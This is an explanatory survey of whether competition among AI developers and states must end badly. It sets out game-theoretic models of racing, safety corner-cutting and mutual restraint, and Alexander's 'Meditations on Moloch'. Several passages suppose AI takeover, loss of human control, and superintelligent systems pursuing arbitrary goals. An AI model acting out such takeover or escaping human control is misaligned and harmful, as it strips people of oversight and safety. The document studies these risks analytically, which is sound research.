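# Must competition over AI end badly? The case for and against inevitability

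## The claim that competition over AI must end badly

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their governments are also competing for the economic and military power these systems may bring. Several of the people in charge are building the systems even though they think them dangerous. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, most heads of the Western companies have publicly called an AI takeover a real concern, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the probability at 10% or more.

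Some writers hold the inevitability thesis, the claim that competition over powerful AI will lead to a lose-lose outcome whatever the competitors want. A lose-lose outcome is worse for every party than another they could have reached together. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a commentator with no sympathy for the AI safety movement, who put it this way: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to."

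### The argument

Different writers supply different parts of the case. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Several competitors are building powerful AI, and none of them controls the rest.
2. Each gains on its rivals by sacrificing something that all of them value, such as time for safety testing or human control over decisions.
3. A competitor that refuses the sacrifice falls behind while the others carry on, so none can stop the process alone.
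4. The competitors cannot enforce an agreement to refuse together, because cheating would pay well and be easy to hide.
5. AI removes the limits that have so far kept this sort of competition tolerable.

Therefore competition over AI ends in a lose-lose outcome, and a very large one.

*Driven to Extinction*, a book that defends the most uncompromising version of the thesis, blames "structural forces" in capitalism and geopolitics and says explicitly that bad actors are not the cause. On the first premise, it argues that control over AI will spread because AI needs only knowledge, code and computing power, whereas a nuclear bomb needs uranium and centrifuges. The book also concedes that today's AI systems take enormous infrastructure. Its prediction therefore depends on computing becoming cheaper, which might not happen.

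Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), carefully defend the second premise in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Most industries, they note, already give companies reasons to make safe products. Customers pay more for them, courts award damages when products cause harm, and regulators step in. They think all of these work less well for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, as faulty brakes injure pedestrians as well as drivers. Caution also takes time, and delay is a serious disadvantage if there is a large first-mover prize (what the first to build or deploy a system gains over those who come later). But they admit that the prize may be small or absent, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they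 have done better than the pioneers. They present the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction that those scenarios will happen.

The third premise comes up most often in policy debate, usually in arguments about China. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a 2025 argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and then disputes the idea. On enforcement, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms control deal over superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would be extremely unstable because a country that broke out of it might win outright. He pointed to the record of treaties on climate change, which he considered a much easier problem.

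Even if all of this is true, the result could still be bearable. Countries waste money on armies that they would all rather not need, but they survive. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, a short entry from a research group that studies the future of AI, raises this objection, saying that its contributors know of no case in which such dynamics produced a disaster on the scale of human extinction. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise to show that the result would be a catastrophe rather than ordinary waste.

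### Two strengths, two endings

The strong form of the thesis is that nothing can prevent disaster. *Driven to Extinction* describes the loss of human control as "the deterministic unfolding of cause and effect" and expects no regulation to stop it, though it soon afterwards calls the same loss only "near-inevitable". The weak form is that disaster is the default unless something unusual prevents it. For example, *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, holds that a winner-takes-all race is heading for a crash and that the way to stop it is to restructure the game. Aschenbrenner also belongs here, since he called the odds of a good enough agreement slim but not zero.

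A single workable way out refutes the strong form of the claim, however unlikely anyone is to take it. To refute the weak form, a critic also has to show that ways out are easy or common enough for fairly ordinary governments and companies to find them.

The strong form of the claim has a further problem in *Driven to Extinction*, which also claims that no AI capable of rewriting itself will keep the goals its makers gave it. If that is right, even a lone developer with no rivals and unlimited patience would end in disaster, and competition only affects when it happens. The claim about competition needs an argument that does not depend on the claim about self-rewriting AI.

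Writers also tend to treat two different endings as one. In one, developers skimp on safety to be first, and somebody deploys a system that causes a sudden catastrophe. In the other, companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems a little at a time, because those who do outcompete those who hold back, until people live in a society that nobody chose or can leave. Each would be a dystopian equilibrium, meaning a lasting lose-lose outcome on a large scale. *Driven to Extinction* includes both in one chapter, which describes an arms race between states and "thousands of incremental steps, each justifiable on its own".

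A race to catastrophe needs a big prize for being first, though, whereas the slide can happen without any such prize or even an endpoint. One example from AI Impacts is shopping. Consumers today do not compare every price, which leaves firms some slack to treat their staff well. AI tools that compared everything would remove that slack, leaving many workers worse off and saving buyers very little, even without a race. A treaty that halted the training of larger models for ten years might prevent the sudden catastrophe but do nothing about the shopping tools, which need no larger model.

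Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish between a race to a definitive endpoint and a perpetual race to stay ahead. They regard the evidence for an endpoint as speculative.

### Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

The fullest defence of the fifth premise is a blog essay, Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander took the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for whatever keeps a system going when everyone inside it hates it. He asks the reader to imagine a country with two rules. Every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. The system needs no dictator, because each citizen obeys for fear of the others, who obey for the same reason.

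Alexander uses the term "multipolar trap" for a situation in which many competitors sacrifice something they all value because whoever keeps it loses to whoever does not. A garment maker would like to pay his workers more, but rivals with lower prices would bankrupt him. Parents take second jobs to bid for houses near good schools, and because all of them do it, they end up with the same houses and less time. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers who may well have lived better. In one example, rats on an island give up art to forage, since the rats that keep painting leave fewer descendants. Cancer cells copy themselves until they kill the body that feeds them. Alexander adds four cases where competition is weaker and the result is only stagnation, including scientists who stick with bad statistical methods and legislators who keep subsidies that few of them would defend.

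Alexander lists four things that keep traps from making life much worse, even if they are everywhere. He argues that technology will weaken each one.

Spare resources are the first limit on the harm competition does. They let people make art and be kind without starving. But populations grow until they use up the surplus, and an artificial mind that can copy itself could multiply in hours as much as human families do in generations.

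Physical limits also restrain cruelty. A slave owner who refuses to feed his slaves or let them sleep gets less work out of them, so beyond some point, more cruelty is unprofitable. Drugs can push that point back, and using robots that need neither food nor sleep removes the limit.

People's wants also matter, because businesses and politicians often win by satisfying them. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract pickers. Once a machine picks better and more cheaply, the owner has no reason to care what the pickers want. Alexander similarly fears that as propaganda improves, winning votes will depend less and less on governing well.

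That leaves coordination, meaning laws, customs and agreements with some means of punishing those who break them. He grants that technology can help, since people can organise more easily online. But coordination works only while the coordinators hold most of the force, and a superintelligence would take that advantage away.

Alexander expects one of two endings, "absent an extraordinary effort". Either a superintelligence remakes the world for some arbitrary purpose, or artificial minds compete until they have removed every trait that doesn't help them compete, perhaps including consciousness. He thinks small protected communities would not save anyone, because a society that bans dangerous technology still has to survive against neighbours that allow it. The only way out he sees is a "gardener", a single superintelligence that shares human values and gets far enough ahead to suppress all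 competition permanently, so he holds the weak form of the claim.

The gardener is an awkward way out, because if whoever builds it decides the future permanently, the prize for being first is as large as it can be and each competitor has the strongest reason to hurry. A single enforcing power also has dangers of its own. The evidence for the rest of the essay is thinner than its many examples suggest, since Alexander chose cases where competition ended badly and nobody has counted the ones where it did not. AI Impacts notes that AI could improve these dynamics as well as worsen them. For instance, better information about who is ahead can calm an arms race, because rivals race hardest when they are unsure who will win. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, complains that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, when a figure of 95% would already allow niceness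 to win. That objection seems right for some of his cases and wrong for others. A few principled volunteers might get scientists to change their statistics, but they would not do much for the garment maker, whose least scrupulous rival sets the price.

### Two games

The scientists and the garment makers face different incentives, though both situations are called traps. Each scientist would willingly switch to better methods once the others had, whereas a garment maker would still gain by cutting wages even if every rival paid well.

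Game theory makes this difference precise. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each either race, developing at full speed, or pace, advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work advances. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
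|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 2, when both could have had 4 by pacing. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners.

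In another version of the game, the only change is that racing against a rival that paces brings 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the first-mover prize is smaller than A had thought, or because a lone racer can also cause an accident that ruins the prize.

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to pace if B paces, but still prefers to race if B races. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, and which one results depends on what each developer expects the other to do, so a good outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. Pacing is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race should therefore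 race, although both would be happier if neither did.

Askell and colleagues name five things that help companies cooperate. Four are payoffs in this table: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain for whoever defects alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. The fifth is trust, represented by *p*.

Suppose both developers learn that mutual racing is worse than they thought, worth 1 to each instead of 2. In the assurance game, this lowers the confidence A needs before pacing to just better than even odds that B will pace too. In the prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, since racing still beats pacing whatever the other developer does. Warnings about where the race leads will not stop a developer in that position unless they also persuade it that racing while the other paces is dangerous.

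Much of the argument over AI is about which payoff table is right. Ash thinks that pausing would make sense only if the probability of catastrophe were well above 50%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the threshold much lower for anyone who regards extinction as far worse than victory is good. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good for whoever does it, "even selfishly". Neither camp's view fits the case where the developers would rather all race than all pace, which can happen when winning is worth a lot and the danger looks small. The race is then not a lose-lose outcome for them, however bad it may be for everyone else.

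Both tables also assume that the developers choose once. John Nash pointed out to Flood and Dresher that repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma. If the game has no fixed last round, it can be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects, and then defect in every later round.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Formal models can show whether a prize for sacrifice, together with the lack of any enforceable agreement (premises 2 to 4), forces rivals into a bad equilibrium, and what has to change before it stops doing so. They cannot show that the prize exists, which requires measurements of how much the leader gains, how many developers are near the front, how long a company can hide a new capability, and how well inspectors could detect cheating. These measurements bear on premises 1, 2 and 4.

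Experiments with people test the premises' assumption that people will defect when they can gain by it. The stakes in a laboratory are small, so the results apply to national governments only with some caution. Simulations and live markets with AI agents bear more directly on premise 5, because they can show whether the agents compete more ruthlessly than the people they replace or cooperate more easily.

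History is the best test of premise 4, since earlier rivals also had to decide whether to trust agreements they could not fully check. It is a much weaker test of premise 5, the claim that AI will remove limits no earlier technology removed. The recent conduct of AI companies and governments bears directly on premises 3 and 4, but it is hard to interpret. A company trapped in a race and one that simply wants to win it will do most of the same things, and may well make the same public statements. Telling them apart requires cases where a rival slowed down or offered to.

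## Models in which racing is the only rational choice

Several researchers have turned premises 2 to 4 into formal models. They specify what each competitor gains by hurrying, assume that no agreement can be enforced, and work out what happens if everyone acts in their own interest. Three of these models give the inevitability thesis real support, though each rests on assumptions that a critic could reject.

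### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the three, came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

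A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can seldom win by being reckless if capabilities range up to 10. If they range only up to 0.1, recklessness almost entirely determines which team wins.

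Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then picks the same safety level and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the gain is *se* times the extra chance of winning. The price is that its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

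*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

More enmity therefore means less safety. So do more teams, even though they don't make cutting corners any more effective. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and a team that probably won't win has little reason to care whether its own AI is safe. With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

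The risk is greater when all capabilities are public, because the leading team can see exactly how far ahead it is. Call its lead Δ, its safety level *s* and the enmity between teams *e*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gives up when these are equal, so the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster, because if it were any more cautious, its rival would overtake it.

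The paper also covers the case where each team knows only its own capability. Its formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information. More teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to a little over 1%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

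How strongly these results support the inevitability thesis depends on *μ*, which measures how much skill matters. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions, and disaster is certain. But in the top left cell of the table, two teams that hate each other as much as the model allows still take every precaution. Competition leads to catastrophe only for some parameter values, which is not enough to establish the strong form of the thesis.

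The model also doesn't explain why anyone invests in the first place, as three RAND Corporation researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, no team can choose to stay out of the race, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Researchers therefore can't use it to test whether fear of a catastrophe would make competitors stop.

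### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the political economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

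Their first result is that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises total spending on speed, lowers spending on safety, and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. A single firm holding the whole pool might still hurry to get the benefits sooner, but it would have no rival to beat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a related model to separate the pressure to hurry into three parts. The first is discounting, the preference for earlier benefits, which a lone developer would also feel. The others are the contest for first place and the hazard externality, the danger that a firm imposes on others and so leaves out of its own calculations.

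In the second, stranger result, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. In smaller markets, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI.

Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so dropping out would give it little protection and end its chance of winning the prize. According to the article, this may explain why some heads of AI companies publicly warn about the technology while spending billions on it. They may also want regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up.

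Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses once the number of firms passes the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. This is a reason to doubt the popular idea that restricting computing power must reduce the danger.

Unlike developers in a prisoner's dilemma, these firms have a reason to slow down when a competitor does. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, the others will too, and all of them can end up better off. When the others are racing hard, though, a firm's best reply is to race hard as well. Making a commitment convincing is difficult, and according to premise 4, competitors can't do it.

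The result about fragmentation is also less secure than it looks. Polborn, one of the three researchers behind it, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players choose how much of an unsafe activity to do, and everyone dies if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. In Armstrong's model, adding teams can raise or lower the danger, depending on what the teams know and how much skill matters. A single model is probably not enough to justify merging or breaking up AI companies for the sake of safety.

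### Tan's "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance researcher, makes the boldest claim of the three. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), he argues that competitors would be just as willing to risk a catastrophe if it were worse. He has AI competition between the United States and China in mind, but he thinks the argument would also apply to autonomous weapons or dangerous biological research.

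Two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader, and the other is the follower. Tan uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI that works safely.
- *π* is the probability that it does.
- *I* is what the leader has to invest.
- *D* is what a catastrophe costs each player.
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize.

The payoffs are:

Leader: *L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

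Follower: *F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term (1 − *π*)*D*, the expected loss from catastrophe, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe harms everyone, whoever caused it. A player who lets the other go first gets no protection from the other's mistakes.

A player would rather lead than follow when *L* is greater than *F*. Subtracting one line from the other removes the catastrophe term and leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I* > 0. So the prize at which players start trying to get in first, the preemption threshold, is

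*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

There is no *D* in it. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

It's a separate question whether deploying is worth doing at all, compared with getting nothing and losing nothing. That requires *L* to be above zero, which gives what Tan calls the survival threshold:

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Here *D* remains, and a worse catastrophe requires a bigger prize to justify the risk.

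Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI has an 80% chance of working safely, the investment is 10 and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The preemption threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5, and the survival threshold is (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5. Now suppose the prize is worth 25, between the two thresholds. The leader expects 20 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the investment, or −10 in total. The follower expects −20. Each player would therefore rather deploy than be the follower, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region".

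If the loss from the catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, the survival threshold rises to 62.5 and the preemption threshold stays at 12.5. The leader now expects −30 and the follower −40, so leading is still better by 10. The suicide region has grown, and Tan concludes that greater danger only increases the number of situations in which rational players deploy against their own interests.

Someone deciding for both players would want a prize of at least 62.5 even with the original catastrophe, because that person would count the loss of 100 twice. The calculation leaves out everyone else on Earth, so the true gap between what the players do and what would be best is presumably much larger.

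Even in Tan's model, a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, could make developers wait if it convinced them that their systems were less reliable than they had thought. Tan uses the cancellation effect to argue that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, but this holds only if the disaster just makes developers fear failure more. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because AGI that fails also brings no prize. If the chance of safe success were 40% instead of 80%, the preemption threshold would double to 25.

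### The saviour premium

Players often don't consider AGI equally safe in either's hands, although the discussion so far has assumed they do. Tan reads Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI head Sam Altman as each justifying his own company's speed by the danger of leaving AGI to someone else.

Let *π*₁ be the chance of safe success if a player deploys AGI itself, and *π*₂ the chance it gives its rival. With *S* = 0, the advantage of leading becomes

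*L* − *F* = *π*₁*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂)

Tan calls the last part the saviour premium, the value of keeping a dangerous technology away from someone who would handle it worse. Suppose a player puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the player's preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss would be 200, the threshold falls to zero, so the player would deploy AGI even if the prize were worthless. The loss from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger loss now speeds up the race. The people most afraid of AI may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, if they trust themselves more than their competitors.

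Both players can believe this at once, though at least one of them must be wrong. Under the same formula, a player that thought its rival slightly safer, with the two percentages swapped, would hold off until the prize reached 20. Hardly anyone in the industry seems to describe a rival as safer, so this result is unlikely to offer much comfort.

### What if the rival would wait?

Tan's preemption threshold compares leading with following, but a player that waits becomes a follower only if the other player deploys AGI. If both wait, there is no catastrophe and both get 0. Suppose the prize is 25 and the catastrophe cost is 100. If both try to deploy, and each is equally likely to be first, each gets −15 on average.

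| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
| **A deploys** | −10, −20 | −15, −15 |

A does best by matching B's choice. If B waits, for example, A gets 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying. This is an assurance game, and mutual waiting is an equilibrium. Racing is the only rational choice for a player that expects its rival to race.

The same calculation for other prizes shows where the real prisoner's dilemma is:

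| Value of the prize | Best reply if the rival waits | Best reply if the rival deploys | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait | Wait | Nobody wants to deploy |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Wait | Deploy | Assurance game |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Both prefer racing to mutual waiting |

The suicide region and the assurance game cover the same prizes, so when Tan shows that a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, he also shows that it widens the range in which two players could safely leave AGI alone. A worse catastrophe also means that a player needs less confidence in its rival to choose waiting. At a prize of 25, a player should wait if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will wait. If the loss from catastrophe is 200, that threshold falls to one in seven.

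The same reasoning explains the low threshold for restraint in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. For a player who thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, building AI alone becomes a bad bet once the probability of doom reaches 10%. This threshold does not depend on how much the player would hate to lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep adjusting their speed, and likewise find that high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

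Abraham and her RAND colleagues had already raised this kind of objection. In their model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the advantage of accelerating alone outweighs the shared harm from a catastrophe, and an assurance game if the harm is greater. Tan replies that this describes the situation before a race begins. His model starts with the race already under way, so the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

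This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a rival's rapid development of AGI doesn't show that it will deploy AGI when it expects to lose by doing so. When deciding whether to deploy, the rival faces the same payoffs and would also prefer that both wait. Assuming that it will deploy anyway takes for granted most of what the model was supposed to prove.

Still, a rival's haste is evidence about what it will do next. If China's leaders see American companies taking risks to get ahead, they can reasonably doubt that those companies will stop at the end. And if they put the chance of stopping below one in three, deploying is the better choice on these numbers. So Tan fairly describes what happens once trust has gone. That supports a weak form of the thesis, in which mutual suspicion is the default, but not the strong form.

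A player's own behaviour also affects how much the players trust each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, a possibility that Tan's assumption rules out by treating the rival's choice as settled. On the other side, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, gives reasons to think that lost trust would be hard to rebuild. Fishing fleets can see the results of overfishing and meet again every year, whereas AI companies mostly can't see a rival's lead and may get only one round. The post calls the race a permanent prisoner's dilemma, but concedes that it moves towards an assurance game if whoever races is likely to lose control of the result.

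Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same assumption. In his version of the Cold War, a country that holds back gets about 0, because fear of retaliation also holds back its enemy. The threshold for striking first then has the same formula as the survival threshold for AGI, and it rises with how damaging war would be. The two cases differ only in what a player can expect if it waits. Tan explains this difference by arguing that nobody can retaliate against a rival with AGI. That difference is real, but a rival that believed in a 20% chance of catastrophe would have its own reason to hold back. The blog post expresses doubt that this would deter as well as retaliation does, since people disagree about whether the danger exists. That seems right, and it makes shared beliefs about the risk very important.

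The cancellation also assumes that waiting gains no time. In Tan's model, AGI gets safer the longer people work on safety, but the cancellation compares the leader and the follower at the same moment. Suppose the chance of safe success rises from 80% to 90% before the rival is ready to deploy. The follower then expects −10, the same as the leader would have expected from going first. If a catastrophe costs 200, waiting is better, at −20 against −30. On Tan's learning curve, if reaching 80% took five years, reaching 90% would take a little over two more. The cancellation is therefore nearly exact when the rival is days behind, but badly wrong when it is years behind. Tan accepts a version of this, saying that a leader who could reliably see that its rival was far behind would go back to putting safety first, but he adds that a rival who saw the leader about to finish might rush out something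 unsafe.

A better argument for Tan's assumption comes from the older economics of preemption, which he cites. Suppose the prize is worth 25 today and both players expect it to keep growing. Once it passes 37.5, each will deploy whatever the other does. A player who foresees this would rather deploy slightly early, at 37, and lose 0.4 than risk becoming the follower and losing 20. Its rival can work this out and would deploy at 36. The same reasoning continues down to 12.5, where leader and follower both expect to lose 20, so being first no longer has any advantage.

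If that chain of reasoning holds, the assurance game gives no protection, because mutual waiting can't last. But it holds only if both players expect that deploying will one day be worthwhile on its own. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any prize is good may doubt this unless safety becomes nearly certain. Each player must also be confident that the other will follow the reasoning through every step and deploy at a heavy loss, even though both could stay at 0 for the time being.

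## Models in which rivals can rationally hold back

Tan's players assume that the other side will deploy. Other researchers have let both sides choose whether to deploy, and in their models mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the danger is large enough. Each side still needs some confidence that the other will hold back, and how much it needs varies enormously with the payoffs.

### Danger against a head start

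Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the extra danger.

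Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. The countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if the head start is worth less than *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, for example, the head start is worth 16. A cost of 10 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 25 gets them out of it. But if neglecting safety bought more speed, so that *x* fell to 0.1, the head start would be worth 32 and a cost of 25 would no longer be enough.

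If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is still better by 16, which is Tan's cancellation effect again. However great the danger, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that is already accelerating. But a greater danger does reduce how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. On these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will is above 16/*c*, which is 64% if *c* is 25 and 16% if *c* is 100.

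Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so. For simplicity, suppose also that their income before AGI doesn't depend on their pace. A country that accelerates first now has a head start for only one round, which makes the head start worth 1.6 instead of 16, while the resulting race lowers its payoff by *c* no matter when AGI arrives. Restraint is stable if *c* is above 1.6. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, *c* has to be above 8.

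So repeated dealings help a great deal while AGI is some way off, provided each country can see what the other did in the last round, but much less once both sides think AGI is near. Extra income from accelerating, such as sales of better products along the way, also makes cheating more attractive.

### How much trust a pause needs

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out to refute Hunter Ash, who argued that AI is worse than nuclear weapons because a country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it. If AGI is as dangerous as the safety movement believes, then in Ash's view building it is the same act as firing it, and a country that waits has nothing to retaliate with. Ash's 50% threshold for a pause comes from this argument.

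The essay's author, who teaches philosophy, replies with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. Winning is worth *W*, losing to a rival's well-behaved system is worth −*W*, and doom is worth −*D* to everyone. The winner loses control of its system with probability *q*. Building while the rival pauses is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative if

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

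Ash's 50% threshold is correct if doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. The threshold falls to the 10% mentioned earlier if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Above this threshold a mutual pause is an equilibrium, but it may still be very hard to reach. The same payoffs imply that a side should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above (1 − *q*)*W* / *qD*:

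| Probability of doom | Trust needed if doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good | Trust needed if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

A government that puts the probability of doom at 10% and thinks doom nine times as bad as victory is good would therefore need complete certainty about its rival. The essay's author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. How hard they are depends mostly on how bad the two sides think doom is, and people disagree about that at least as much as about its probability.

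The best replies in the discussion under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* are about the value of winning. One commenter suggested that victory might be at least as good as doom is bad for someone who wants to shape the future of the universe. The commenter added a more ordinary motive, which is that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying in a few decades and living more or less forever. The author answered that most people in government don't count on longer lives when they think about AI. The commenter replied that leaders will probably start to take life extension seriously at about the same time as extinction, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. That seems right, and it's a problem for the essay, because the threshold goes back to 50% if *W* is as large as *D*.

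The commenter also thought losing might not be so terrible if the winner shares most of your values. This doesn't change the threshold, but it makes trust less risky. With a 20% probability of doom that is nine times as bad as victory is good, the trust needed falls from 44% to 29% if losing carries no penalty. But when losing is less bad, both sides prefer a race to a pause if the danger is low enough.

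In all these calculations, one reckless builder creates as much danger as two. The same discussion also covers the case where a loser's uncontrolled system can cause doom too. Every additional builder then adds to the danger, and when the danger is high enough, pausing is best whatever the rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a similar case among four "strategic worlds", which depend on the size of the catastrophic risk and the capability gap between two states. In one world both states find it rational to pause, and in another the result depends on trust.

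### Two firms and a moving safety line

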